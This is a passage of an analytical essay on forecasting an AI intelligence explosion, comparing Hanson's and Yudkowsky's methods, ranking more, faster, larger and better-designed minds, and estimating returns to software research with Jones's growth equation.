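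Yudkowsky was arguing only that progress would speed up a lot, and he did not believe either date. He supported his argument with the extreme case of a mind running a million times faster than a human one. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and live through the equivalent of the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He found it hard to believe that engineers who lived at that speed would still need 18 calendar months for each new generation of chips, even though some of their work would have to wait for the outside world.

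A reader called Russell raised a good objection in the comments on *The Weak Inside View*. Computers already helped engineers design chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened. He concluded that each generation of chips is harder to design than the last and needs more machine help just to keep up the pace.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first doubling again takes 18 months, and each later doubling needs a fixed multiple of the research needed for the one before.

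| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Months for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 |
| 2 times as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | no limit |
| 2.5 times as much | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | no limit |

If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, Moore's law continues at the same pace, and Kurzweil was right. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

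Yudkowsky's answer was that if chips got harder to design that quickly, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress. That would be convincing if the amount of human research had stayed constant, but Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel spent exponentially more researcher-hours and money on successive generations of chips. He also notes that computing power doubled faster than this spending did, which suggests a multiple between 1 and 2. Moore's law would then still speed up if faster thinking can replace additional researchers and factories, which is a large assumption.

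He adds that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep pace with what the industry expected from Moore's law. If so, the trend was partly the result of a business plan, and like the Phillips curve, it could change when policy changed.

### What the reactor's record could hide

Fermi's 1942 reactor shows how badly a consistent trend can mislead. His team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages, and after each stage the neutron level rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. With a multiplication factor of 1.0006, it climbed for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reaction down.

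That afternoon, Fermi correctly predicted that the neutron level would keep rising, because he knew that the next step would push the multiplication factor above one. Someone taking an outside view would have predicted that it would settle again, as it had in every earlier case. Their data would have been excellent, since those cases involved the same pile and the same rod only hours or minutes before.

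Even the new, rising curve didn't show how close the pile was to a much faster reaction. Without the delayed neutrons, the factor was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out. But if the total factor had been roughly 0.6% higher, the immediate neutrons could have sustained the reaction by themselves, and the level would have doubled more than a thousand times as fast.

Fermi, however, had calculated in advance that the reactor would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Nobody can do a similar calculation for minds. The reactor is a good reason not to treat a steady trend as proof that there is no threshold ahead, but it isn't evidence that AI research has one.

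### Who chooses the similar cases?

Taking an outside view also requires deciding which past cases are similar. The choice is obvious for a student with an essay to write, but not for AI. Hanson chose farming and industry, while Kurzweil chose the recent history of computing. A contributor to the website LessWrong, writing as taw, chose beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

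He called this game "reference class tennis" in the 2010 post. Each player can accuse the others of ignoring the outside view, and none can settle the dispute. The right class will be easy to identify after the event, which is too late to help a forecaster.

Similar disagreements arise even when people use almost the same data. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also modelled world output over many thousands of years, but as one continuous acceleration with random shocks. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

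growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup>,

where y is output and s is a constant. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that whenever the economy doubles in size, its growth rate rises by about 46%. The model describes the past well, and it predicts that output will become infinite, most likely around 2047. Hanson's model has a sudden jump to a new steady rate instead.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he thinks it might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He contrasts the result with an ordinary inside view, in which population growth slows and the world economy settles at 2.5% growth a year or less. In the United States, output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman argues that this steadiness is the real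 puzzle, because standard theories of innovation explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

Economists usually assume that productivity rises by a roughly constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence from many countries and periods that it rises by a roughly constant amount. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Extending that trend therefore gives a gradual slowdown in percentage growth.

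One forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve like Roodman's to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population left the curve decades before that date because people began to have fewer children. The Lucas critique is about this kind of change in behaviour, but here the change slowed growth. A forecaster who knows only that the causes of a trend are about to change can't assume that the trend will speed up.

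Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 post that he had offered many arguments besides his projection and had never tried to end the discussion with it. He also saw no sharp line between inside and outside views, and thought the main issue was how well tested a forecaster's concepts are. This is reasonable, but it gives up some of the outside view's appeal, which was that a forecaster could avoid arguing about causes. To defend farming and industry as the right comparison, Hanson has to say which of their features made growth speed up and why AI shares them.

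### The weakness of causal stories

Yudkowsky's method also has a problem, which he acknowledged in "Underconstrained Abstractions", a post in the 2008 debate. Many different causes can explain the same data. For example, Moore's law might describe how chips improve with time, with spending on factories and research, or with the amount of thinking engineers do. All three versions fit the past equally well because time, spending and thinking increased together, but they give different forecasts once engineers can think faster.

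He gave another example from growth economics. In one theory, people create new ideas by combining existing ones, perhaps three at a time. Ten ideas allow 120 such combinations, and a hundred allow 161,700, so people soon have far more ideas than they can explore. The theory may fit the historical data, but the data support only its conclusion that ideas outnumber the people available to explore them, not its account of where ideas come from.

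Causal stories can also lead to wrong predictions. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a human brain uses and worked out when computers would match it. His calculations implied that human-level AI would exist by about 2008. By then, supercomputers were even larger than he had expected, but nobody had built such an AI.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid this kind of failure by claiming less. In what he called the "weak inside view", he reasoned about causes but drew only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments fell heavily on one side. He would say that progress ought to speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should halve. One reader objected that a prediction without a date can't be refuted. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether he should pretend to know when AI would start improving itself.

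Yudkowsky's restraint is honest, but it makes the method hard to check. The one result he said would shock him was a superintelligence that thinks a million times faster than human engineers but makes slower progress. A forecast that rules out so little could be correct but of little use to someone who needs to know whether a change will take a month or a decade. He also admitted in 2008 that he could not think of a historical case in which the two methods had clashed, so neither side could point to a record of success in such cases.

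### When each rule should win

Yudkowsky thinks the right method of prediction depends on the problem. Engineers who understand every part of a machine can calculate how it will behave even if nobody has built one before, as they did with the first moon rocket. People facing a task that others have done many times should, in his view, predict from how those earlier attempts went. If a problem is new and its parts are poorly understood, he recommends the weak inside view.

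Hanson's rule and Yudkowsky's are easier to combine than their debate suggests. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character named Plato defends the outside view by pointing out that even the engineers of a new machine assume each screw will behave as screws have before. The machine is new, but the engineers have tested its parts "near". A causal forecast about AI can meet the same standard if each step rests on something people have already measured.

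Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law rests partly on measurements. Engineers have measured the speed of transistors, biologists have measured the speed of neurons, and Intel's spending gives a rough idea of how much harder chips become to design. This evidence is a good reason to expect some speed-up when the researchers run on the chips they design. But nobody has tested how well faster thinking replaces extra people, factories and experiments, which is a good reason to distrust any predicted date.

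As long as people do the research, a forecaster should normally extend the trend, because arguments that this time is different have usually been wrong. Once AI systems do most of the research, the old trend should no longer be the default, and a forecaster has to ask what the new researchers change. If nearly all the well-tested causes would move progress in the same direction, the forecast should follow them. If they conflict, as when faster researchers speed up progress and harder problems slow it down, the answer depends on the relative size of the effects. A forecaster who can't measure that should give a wide range instead of picking one trend.

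History is still useful for setting that range. A farmer in 1700 would have found today's growth of a few per cent a year as hard to imagine as people now find an economy that doubles in a month. Forecasters can't tell from Hanson's record whether AI will cause another such jump, but the record does show that growth has sped up more than fiftyfold before, so they shouldn't dismiss a causal argument merely because its conclusion sounds absurd.

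## More minds, faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run a thousand artificial researchers, each about as able and as fast as a person. With the same chips, it could instead run a hundred researchers at ten times the speed, or perhaps a hundred with brains ten times as large. It could also use the chips to find a better design, so that the same chips later run researchers who think more effectively. Hanson's model includes only the first option, running more researchers. Yudkowsky's complaint that the model's estimates are too low depends on the other options achieving more with the same computing power.

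In 2013 Yudkowsky put the options in order:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality.

"Quality" here means better cognitive algorithms, the methods a mind uses to turn computation into thought. He introduced the ranking with "informally, it looks to me like", and some parts of it have much better support than others.

### More minds

Adding minds helps most when each can work alone and good results are easy to recognise. If each researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem, seven working independently have about an even chance that at least one succeeds. With a 1% chance each, it takes 69 researchers to reach an even chance, and with 0.1% it takes 693.

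The same difficulty arises when a language model answers a question many times and a program picks the best answer. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computing power. Picking the best answer can also be hard. The simplest method is to take the most common one. Collecting more answers makes this vote more reliable if 40% of the answers are right and 30% share the same mistake, but more likely to be wrong if those percentages are reversed.

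Yudkowsky's example involving people was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from four young chess stars and a fifth master. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, even though, by Yudkowsky's count, the World Team had about 10<sup>18</sup> synapses (connections between neurons) and Kasparov had 10<sup>14</sup>.

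This is weak evidence because Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game, and Yudkowsky added a note that this substantially weakens the example. Most of the voters were also poor players compared with Kasparov. Yet the team played far better than its best members could have alone, so the game is at least as good an example of what organisation can add.

Yudkowsky also thought that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. There were far more scientists in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, but he judged that the world changed no more in the later period. The problems may have got harder, or discoveries may have to come one after another, but he mostly blamed the way people organise science. If he is right, the poor record is weak evidence about AI researchers, who might organise themselves differently and could copy skills directly from one another.

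### Faster minds

The argument for faster minds over more minds is that a computer processor running ten times as fast as an ordinary one can do the work of ten ordinary ones by taking their tasks in turn, but ten ordinary ones can't always do the work of the fast one. Some calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin.

Yudkowsky calls the number of steps that happen one after another "serial causal depth". Human neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred such steps, however many neurons are active at once. An ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> very simple steps in a day. Invention has serial depth too, since nobody could have developed the transistor before someone discovered electricity.

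*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 96 layers that must run one after another. The model can process a text of 32,768 tokens, or pieces of words, in 96 steps, because each layer handles all the tokens at once. Writing a text of that length takes 3,145,728 steps, because the model has to produce one token at a time. A model that reasons in writing before it answers therefore gets far more serial depth than one that answers immediately.

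*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compares serial reasoning with voting among many parallel answers on a long, multi-step task. In one condition, Google's Gemma 3 model reasoned in writing before each answer. In the other, it gave many immediate answers and the majority decided, using about as many tokens in total. Voting helped only slightly, and did worse than both written reasoning and a larger model that answered immediately.

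That result supports ranking both speed and size above number, but the researchers chose a task that suits serial thought. They note that voting does well in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Combining answers in a better way also helps. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small model trained to read eight candidate answers and write a final one beat majority voting. It also came close to models that had learned to reason at length with a similar amount of computing.

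More serial thought doesn't always help, either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can make models worse at tasks that depend on knowing facts. Someone who has never learned a person's date of birth usually can't work it out by thinking longer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the benefit of extra computation differs between families of models, probably because their developers trained them differently. If so, the value of speed depends partly on the design of the mind.

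The benefit of thinking faster also depends on how long a mind has to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematicians, by contrast, wait for almost nothing. Yudkowsky also suggests that if a laboratory closes at night, as most do, so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking must limit its progress more than its equipment does.

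This is good evidence that thinking is the main limit for people, but it doesn't show that thinking would still be the main limit at much higher speeds. If a laboratory uses its equipment for eight hours a day, its researchers could work three times as fast before the equipment was busy around the clock. To go faster still, they would need more equipment or experiments that use less of it.

Although Yudkowsky ranked the speed of minds above their number, by 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key part of an intelligence explosion. Processors had hardly gained any serial speed since 2004. He thought an AI would more likely speed up by finding algorithms that need fewer steps, or by spreading onto more hardware to run more steps at once.

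### Larger minds

A larger mind has more computing elements, all in close communication. Yudkowsky argues that a processor split into ten parts that can exchange only a little information will do no better than the original on any problem and much worse on many. He therefore expects that for many intellectual problems, researchers with brains four times as large would be more useful than four times as many researchers with ordinary brains. The argument is sound for a machine that can use the extra capacity, but we can't use it to estimate how much that capacity would help.

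Yudkowsky compares people with chimpanzees to show that the size or design of minds matters more than their number. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't replace a person, and a million probably couldn't learn linear algebra. This is strong evidence that people have something that more chimpanzees can't replace, but we can learn little from it about what that is, because humans also have language, which lets them build on what others have learned.

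Yudkowsky discusses this confounder. If most of the human advantage comes from sharing knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain, and a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might gain much less. He replies that people may have got only a small part of the possible benefit, since they can't copy a skill from one brain to another. That is plausible, but he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims.

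He also thought that better algorithms, not brain size, explained most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argued that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a person, evolution should have done it in much less time than it took.

Neuroscientists have found evidence against this. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), the human brain follows the same rules of proportion as other primate brains, and is remarkable mainly for how many neurons it has. Humans have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) suggests that superior human abilities might simply reflect that number.

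Limited energy may also explain the long delay. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other apes can't get enough energy to support more neurons, and that human ancestors overcame this limit. The genetic change may have been simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) attributes the enlarged human brain mainly to changes in a few regulators, which made the brain's fast growth before birth continue into infancy. If human ancestors had to wait for more food and not for better algorithms, the long delay doesn't show that algorithms made the difference.

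On this reading, the chimpanzee comparison supports larger minds more than better-designed ones. But brain size doesn't explain everything. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a great ape's (*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, 2024).

Differences among living people are easier to measure. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and intelligence, from a 2005 analysis of 1,530 people. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Even that is probably a little too high, because researchers are more likely to report strong results. A correlation of 0.24 means that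 brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 3.6 points above average.

Yudkowsky warned that the correlation between brain size and IQ has many possible confounders, such as childhood nutrition, which could affect both. Genetic studies make it less likely that nutrition is the whole explanation. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (2020) reports that some of the same genetic differences go with both larger brains and higher intelligence. In *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (2021), Qian, Gao and colleagues used genetic differences in infant head size as a kind of natural experiment and found that people whose genes gave them larger heads tended to be more intelligent. The same genes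 might still affect intelligence in ways that don't involve head size.

Even if brain size causes the whole correlation, it provides little evidence about minds much larger than any human mind, because people's brains differ too little in size. Yudkowsky's own example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more productive than the average scientist but did not seem to have a brain even twice the average size.

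### Better-designed minds

Nobody has built two human-sized minds with different designs and compared them, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution and computer chess.

He looks to evolution for evidence on whether minds become harder to improve as they get better. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first, but it took less time.

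He supports this with a calculation from population genetics. In a population of N, a mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, that is a 6% chance and 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to about 77,000 generations. So if the benefit of each improvement had fallen a hundredfold, brain evolution would almost have stopped.

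Yudkowsky also points out that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A species with better brain algorithms can save energy by doing the same work with a smaller brain, but human ancestors evolved larger brains. He concludes that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient.

These arguments count against the idea that minds always become drastically harder to improve, but they are badly confounded as evidence about design. Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection probably focused more on brains as competition between human ancestors came to depend on intelligence, so the later step may have involved much more selection per year. Skulls also show a brain's size but not its algorithms, and an advantage in having children isn't the same as an advantage in research.

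The fossil record also doesn't show one smooth trend. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brain growth accelerated in more recent lineages. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) found two periods of growth, from 2 million to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between. Since then, people have invented writing, science and computers without larger brains. Average brain size has even fallen since the late Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023).

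Chess gives better evidence, because programmers can run different algorithms on the same hardware. Each time they double the computing power of an unchanged program, it searches about the same distance further ahead and gains about the same number of points in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Better algorithms have raised ratings much more. Yudkowsky gives IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor with 2.4 billion operations a second (2.8 billion, as he writes elsewhere). With a lead of 500 points, Rybka should score about 95% against Deep Blue.

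The comparison is rough because Deep Blue did much of its computation on special chess chips, which a count of ordinary operations leaves out, and because the two machines were rated against different opponents. The difference is still so large that better algorithms must explain much of it. The comparison is Yudkowsky's best evidence that design can matter more than hardware.

People designed the better algorithms that let Rybka play much better chess than Deep Blue. Rybka is no better than Deep Blue at designing chess programs. An intelligence explosion requires better minds to also be better at designing minds.

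### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called this assumption the "proportionality thesis" in *The Singularity*. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. The thesis implies that this machine is also 10% better at designing intelligent systems, so it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

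Whether the thesis is true can depend on how one measures intelligence. If three generations of machine score 100, 110 and 121, each gain is 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers therefore limits the claim to measures that roughly fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also shows that the argument works without general intelligence, as long as one ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that ability, and other important abilities increase along with it.

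Chalmers lists several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, each gain might be smaller than the last, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He thinks shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious problem, but he finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example gives only limited support, because Turing also had training and earlier mathematics to build on, and the computers of the 1940s were not more intelligent than he was.

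In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed "mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, although his argument may depend on it. He also retold a parody that a teacher had suggested to him. In it, a "superteacher" is better at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers, so it could produce still better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. The parody shows that an ability can apply to itself without causing an explosion, but it doesn't refute the thesis, because AI designers could change the brain as well.

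Chalmers doesn't count a mind as more intelligent just because it runs faster, but he argues that speed and number might be enough for something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. A copy of the project's staff would have to run about 160 million times faster than people to do this. At the millionfold speed-up that Yudkowsky thought physically possible, they would need a little under three minutes. So an explosion may not need better designs, even if they add the most per unit of computing power.

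### "The Black Box Fallacy"

In August 2009, eight months after Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's black boxes, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in the Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* that superintelligence itself was the unexplained box. Hall said that people imagine a line with cockroaches at one end and humans in the middle, point to the other end and say that superintelligence must be like that. He compared this to the medieval ranking of beasts, men, angels and God, and to explaining living things by an intelligent designer, which explains nothing unless one knows how the designer thinks.

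Hall's alternative begins with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman and the mathematician John Tukey, who discovered that Feynman counted by talking to himself while Tukey pictured numbers passing by. Hall thought every way of thinking makes some insights easier and others harder, so none is best for all problems. He knew of only two good examples of systems that keep learning and improving for a long time, evolution and the scientific community, and both rely on diversity. He concluded that human-level minds with different specialities, if well organised, "are likely to work as well as any black box".

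Hall's criticism applies to "quality", the top item in Yudkowsky's ranking, which names whatever makes a mind better without specifying what that would be. Critics of the 2013 report have similarly found its framework too abstract. The framework uses a single number for the return on reinvested thought, although the return might be high for minds below the human level and low for minds above it, or the reverse. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that chess, chips and brain evolution follow different curves and that nobody should expect one law to cover them all, but he left how the curves fit together as an open problem.

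Hall had less support for the limit he expected on the size of minds. He argued that evolution had produced intelligence separately in octopuses, birds and primates, but never a superintelligence, because two small brains are usually a better use of resources than one big one. He guessed that AI minds would roughly follow Zipf's law, with the number of minds of each size inversely proportional to that size.

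Tim Tyler, a reader, objected in the comments that this was "hardly a compelling case for a low ceiling". He mentioned the sperm whale's brain, the size of Google's data centres and the long rise in animal brainpower. The whale is a poor example, since whales use more of their brain tissue to run their bodies, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) explains. Data centres are a better example, because birth and the need to find food don't limit their size.

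Even if the sizes of minds follow Zipf's law, some minds could be enormous, because the law gives each size group the same total computing power. If there are a thousand minds of human size, it predicts a hundred that are ten times as large and ten that are a hundred times as large.

Hall answered that the internet is enormous too, but is easier to understand as many parts than as one agent. Tyler still found it useful to think of the internet as the beginning of a planetary nervous system. Part of this disagreement is about where one mind ends and a group begins. If a thousand specialists exchanged thoughts as quickly as the parts of a brain do, Yudkowsky could call them one large mind and Hall a well-organised group. The choice of name wouldn't change their growth, but a model of that growth would have to include what the organisation adds.

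### What the ranking leaves out

The strongest case is for ranking speed above number, because one fast mind can do whatever several slow ones can with the same computing power, as long as it doesn't have to wait for the outside world. The evidence for ranking size above number is reasonable, although it comes mostly from apes and small tests on language models. The evidence for ranking design above everything else is the weakest, because the only evidence that is at all direct comes from chess.

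The order also can't stay the same at every stage. Yudkowsky himself uses the economic rule that a sensible investor moves resources to whatever yields most, until all the yields are about equal. A laboratory that already runs its researchers as fast as its chips allow can't speed them up by adding chips, so it has to use any new chips for something else.

Better design is also hard to compare with the other options because nobody knows how much it would cost to find. A laboratory that doubles its computing power knows how many more copies of an AI it can run, but it could spend the same amount looking for a better algorithm and find nothing.

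However, a better algorithm has the large advantage that every copy can use it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%. It is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, a 1% improvement is worth ten extra researchers to a laboratory that runs a thousand, and ten thousand to one that runs a million. Adding minds therefore makes improving their design more worthwhile, even if adding minds ranks last when each option is considered alone.

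## The feedback loop among identical AI researchers

A better algorithm can also increase the number of AI researchers looking for the next one. If the algorithm lets an AI do the same work with half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a software intelligence explosion as a research workforce that keeps enlarging itself in this way.

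Most forecasts of this loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth driven by human researchers. Applying it to AI requires very little information about the AI. In the simplest version, the AI researchers are as good as human ones, and better software increases their number.

### From human researchers to copies of an AI

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>.

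Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Researchers who work at the same time may make the same discovery or get in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, the rate rises only 1.41 times.

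The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, so growth of 10% a year falls to 5% once A has doubled. With no duplication, the team has to double to bring growth back to 10%. As Ord explains, Jones thought technology had grown exponentially only because it allowed the population to grow exponentially, which provided more researchers.

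For AI, forecasters let A stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning the work an AI does per unit of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research, the size of the workforce is

L = C A,

and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ−β</sup>. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β and falls when λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but the next improvements are harder to find, which divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>.

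The exponent 1 + λ − β is the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1. Existing technology contributes 1 − β directly, and the growing AI workforce contributes λ.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose a laboratory has done 1,000 researcher-years of work, with returns of 2 and no duplicated effort. Another 1,000 researcher-years double the total and quadruple efficiency, so the same chips can run four times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but four times the workforce finishes it in half the time. If returns were 0.5, the workforce would grow by only 41% while the work required doubled, so the next doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last.

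Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to software research | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 75 |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 |
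| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 242 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first two rows, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 41 and 110 months. But it assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, and Ord argues that the time each cycle of the loop takes makes such an outcome harder to reach.

For the same returns, progress accelerates less when researchers duplicate each other's work. With returns of 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last if no work is duplicated, and 0.81 times as long if λ is 0.6.

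More chips would shorten every interval in the table but would not move the laboratory from one row to another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether progress feeds on itself. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether the loop has passed the threshold.

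Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses it for the returns, λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 in the first sense and 1.5 in the second. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so confusing them changes how fast progress is predicted to accelerate, but not whether it does. In this example, someone who took Ord's 1.5 for the returns would expect each doubling to take 0.79 times as long as the last, when the correct figure is 0.71.

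### Estimates from chess and other software

The simplest way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. This works well if both have grown steadily for a long time. Otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong, as Erdil and colleagues show using the chess program Stockfish.

They measured research by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on a shared testing platform. They measured efficiency by converting rating points into computing power, counting about 99 points as a doubling. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. When they fitted a version of Jones's equation that includes randomness to the detailed record from 2013 to 2024, they estimated returns of 0.83.

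The quick method implies that an automated Stockfish team would speed up without limit, while the careful one implies that it would slow down. In the fitted equation, λ is only 0.39, so doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster. Stockfish would have kept improving for a long time even if the number of tests had never grown, but the quick method attributes all the progress to the extra tests.

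For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over some years. They measured the amount of research by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible returns, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the average rate of progress to narrow it.

| Software | Central estimate of returns | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
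| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and its data are poor. The rate of progress comes from a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this claim with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

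The chess estimate uses much better data, but chess developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas. Tests and progress would then rise together even if the tests contributed less than they seem to.

Erdil and colleagues also tested the equation on American productivity from 1948 to 2014, which is close to what Jones designed it for. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in parallel, so the 67 yearly figures are only about as useful as three for telling duplication apart from ideas getting harder to find. The data could not even rule out that adding researchers had no effect. Few people would believe that, but confidence in the equation has to come from elsewhere.

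### From computer vision to an automated laboratory

Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper, which argued that returns might be high enough for a software intelligence explosion, relied heavily on these estimates, as did Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The forecasts that followed are therefore much less independent of one another than one might assume from their number.

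Davidson and Houlden started with a figure from computer vision, where they thought the data were best. They then adjusted it to fit a laboratory in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips no longer grows.

| Step | Estimate of returns after this step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count smarter AI as additional copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
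| Stop the growth of computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy gains running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

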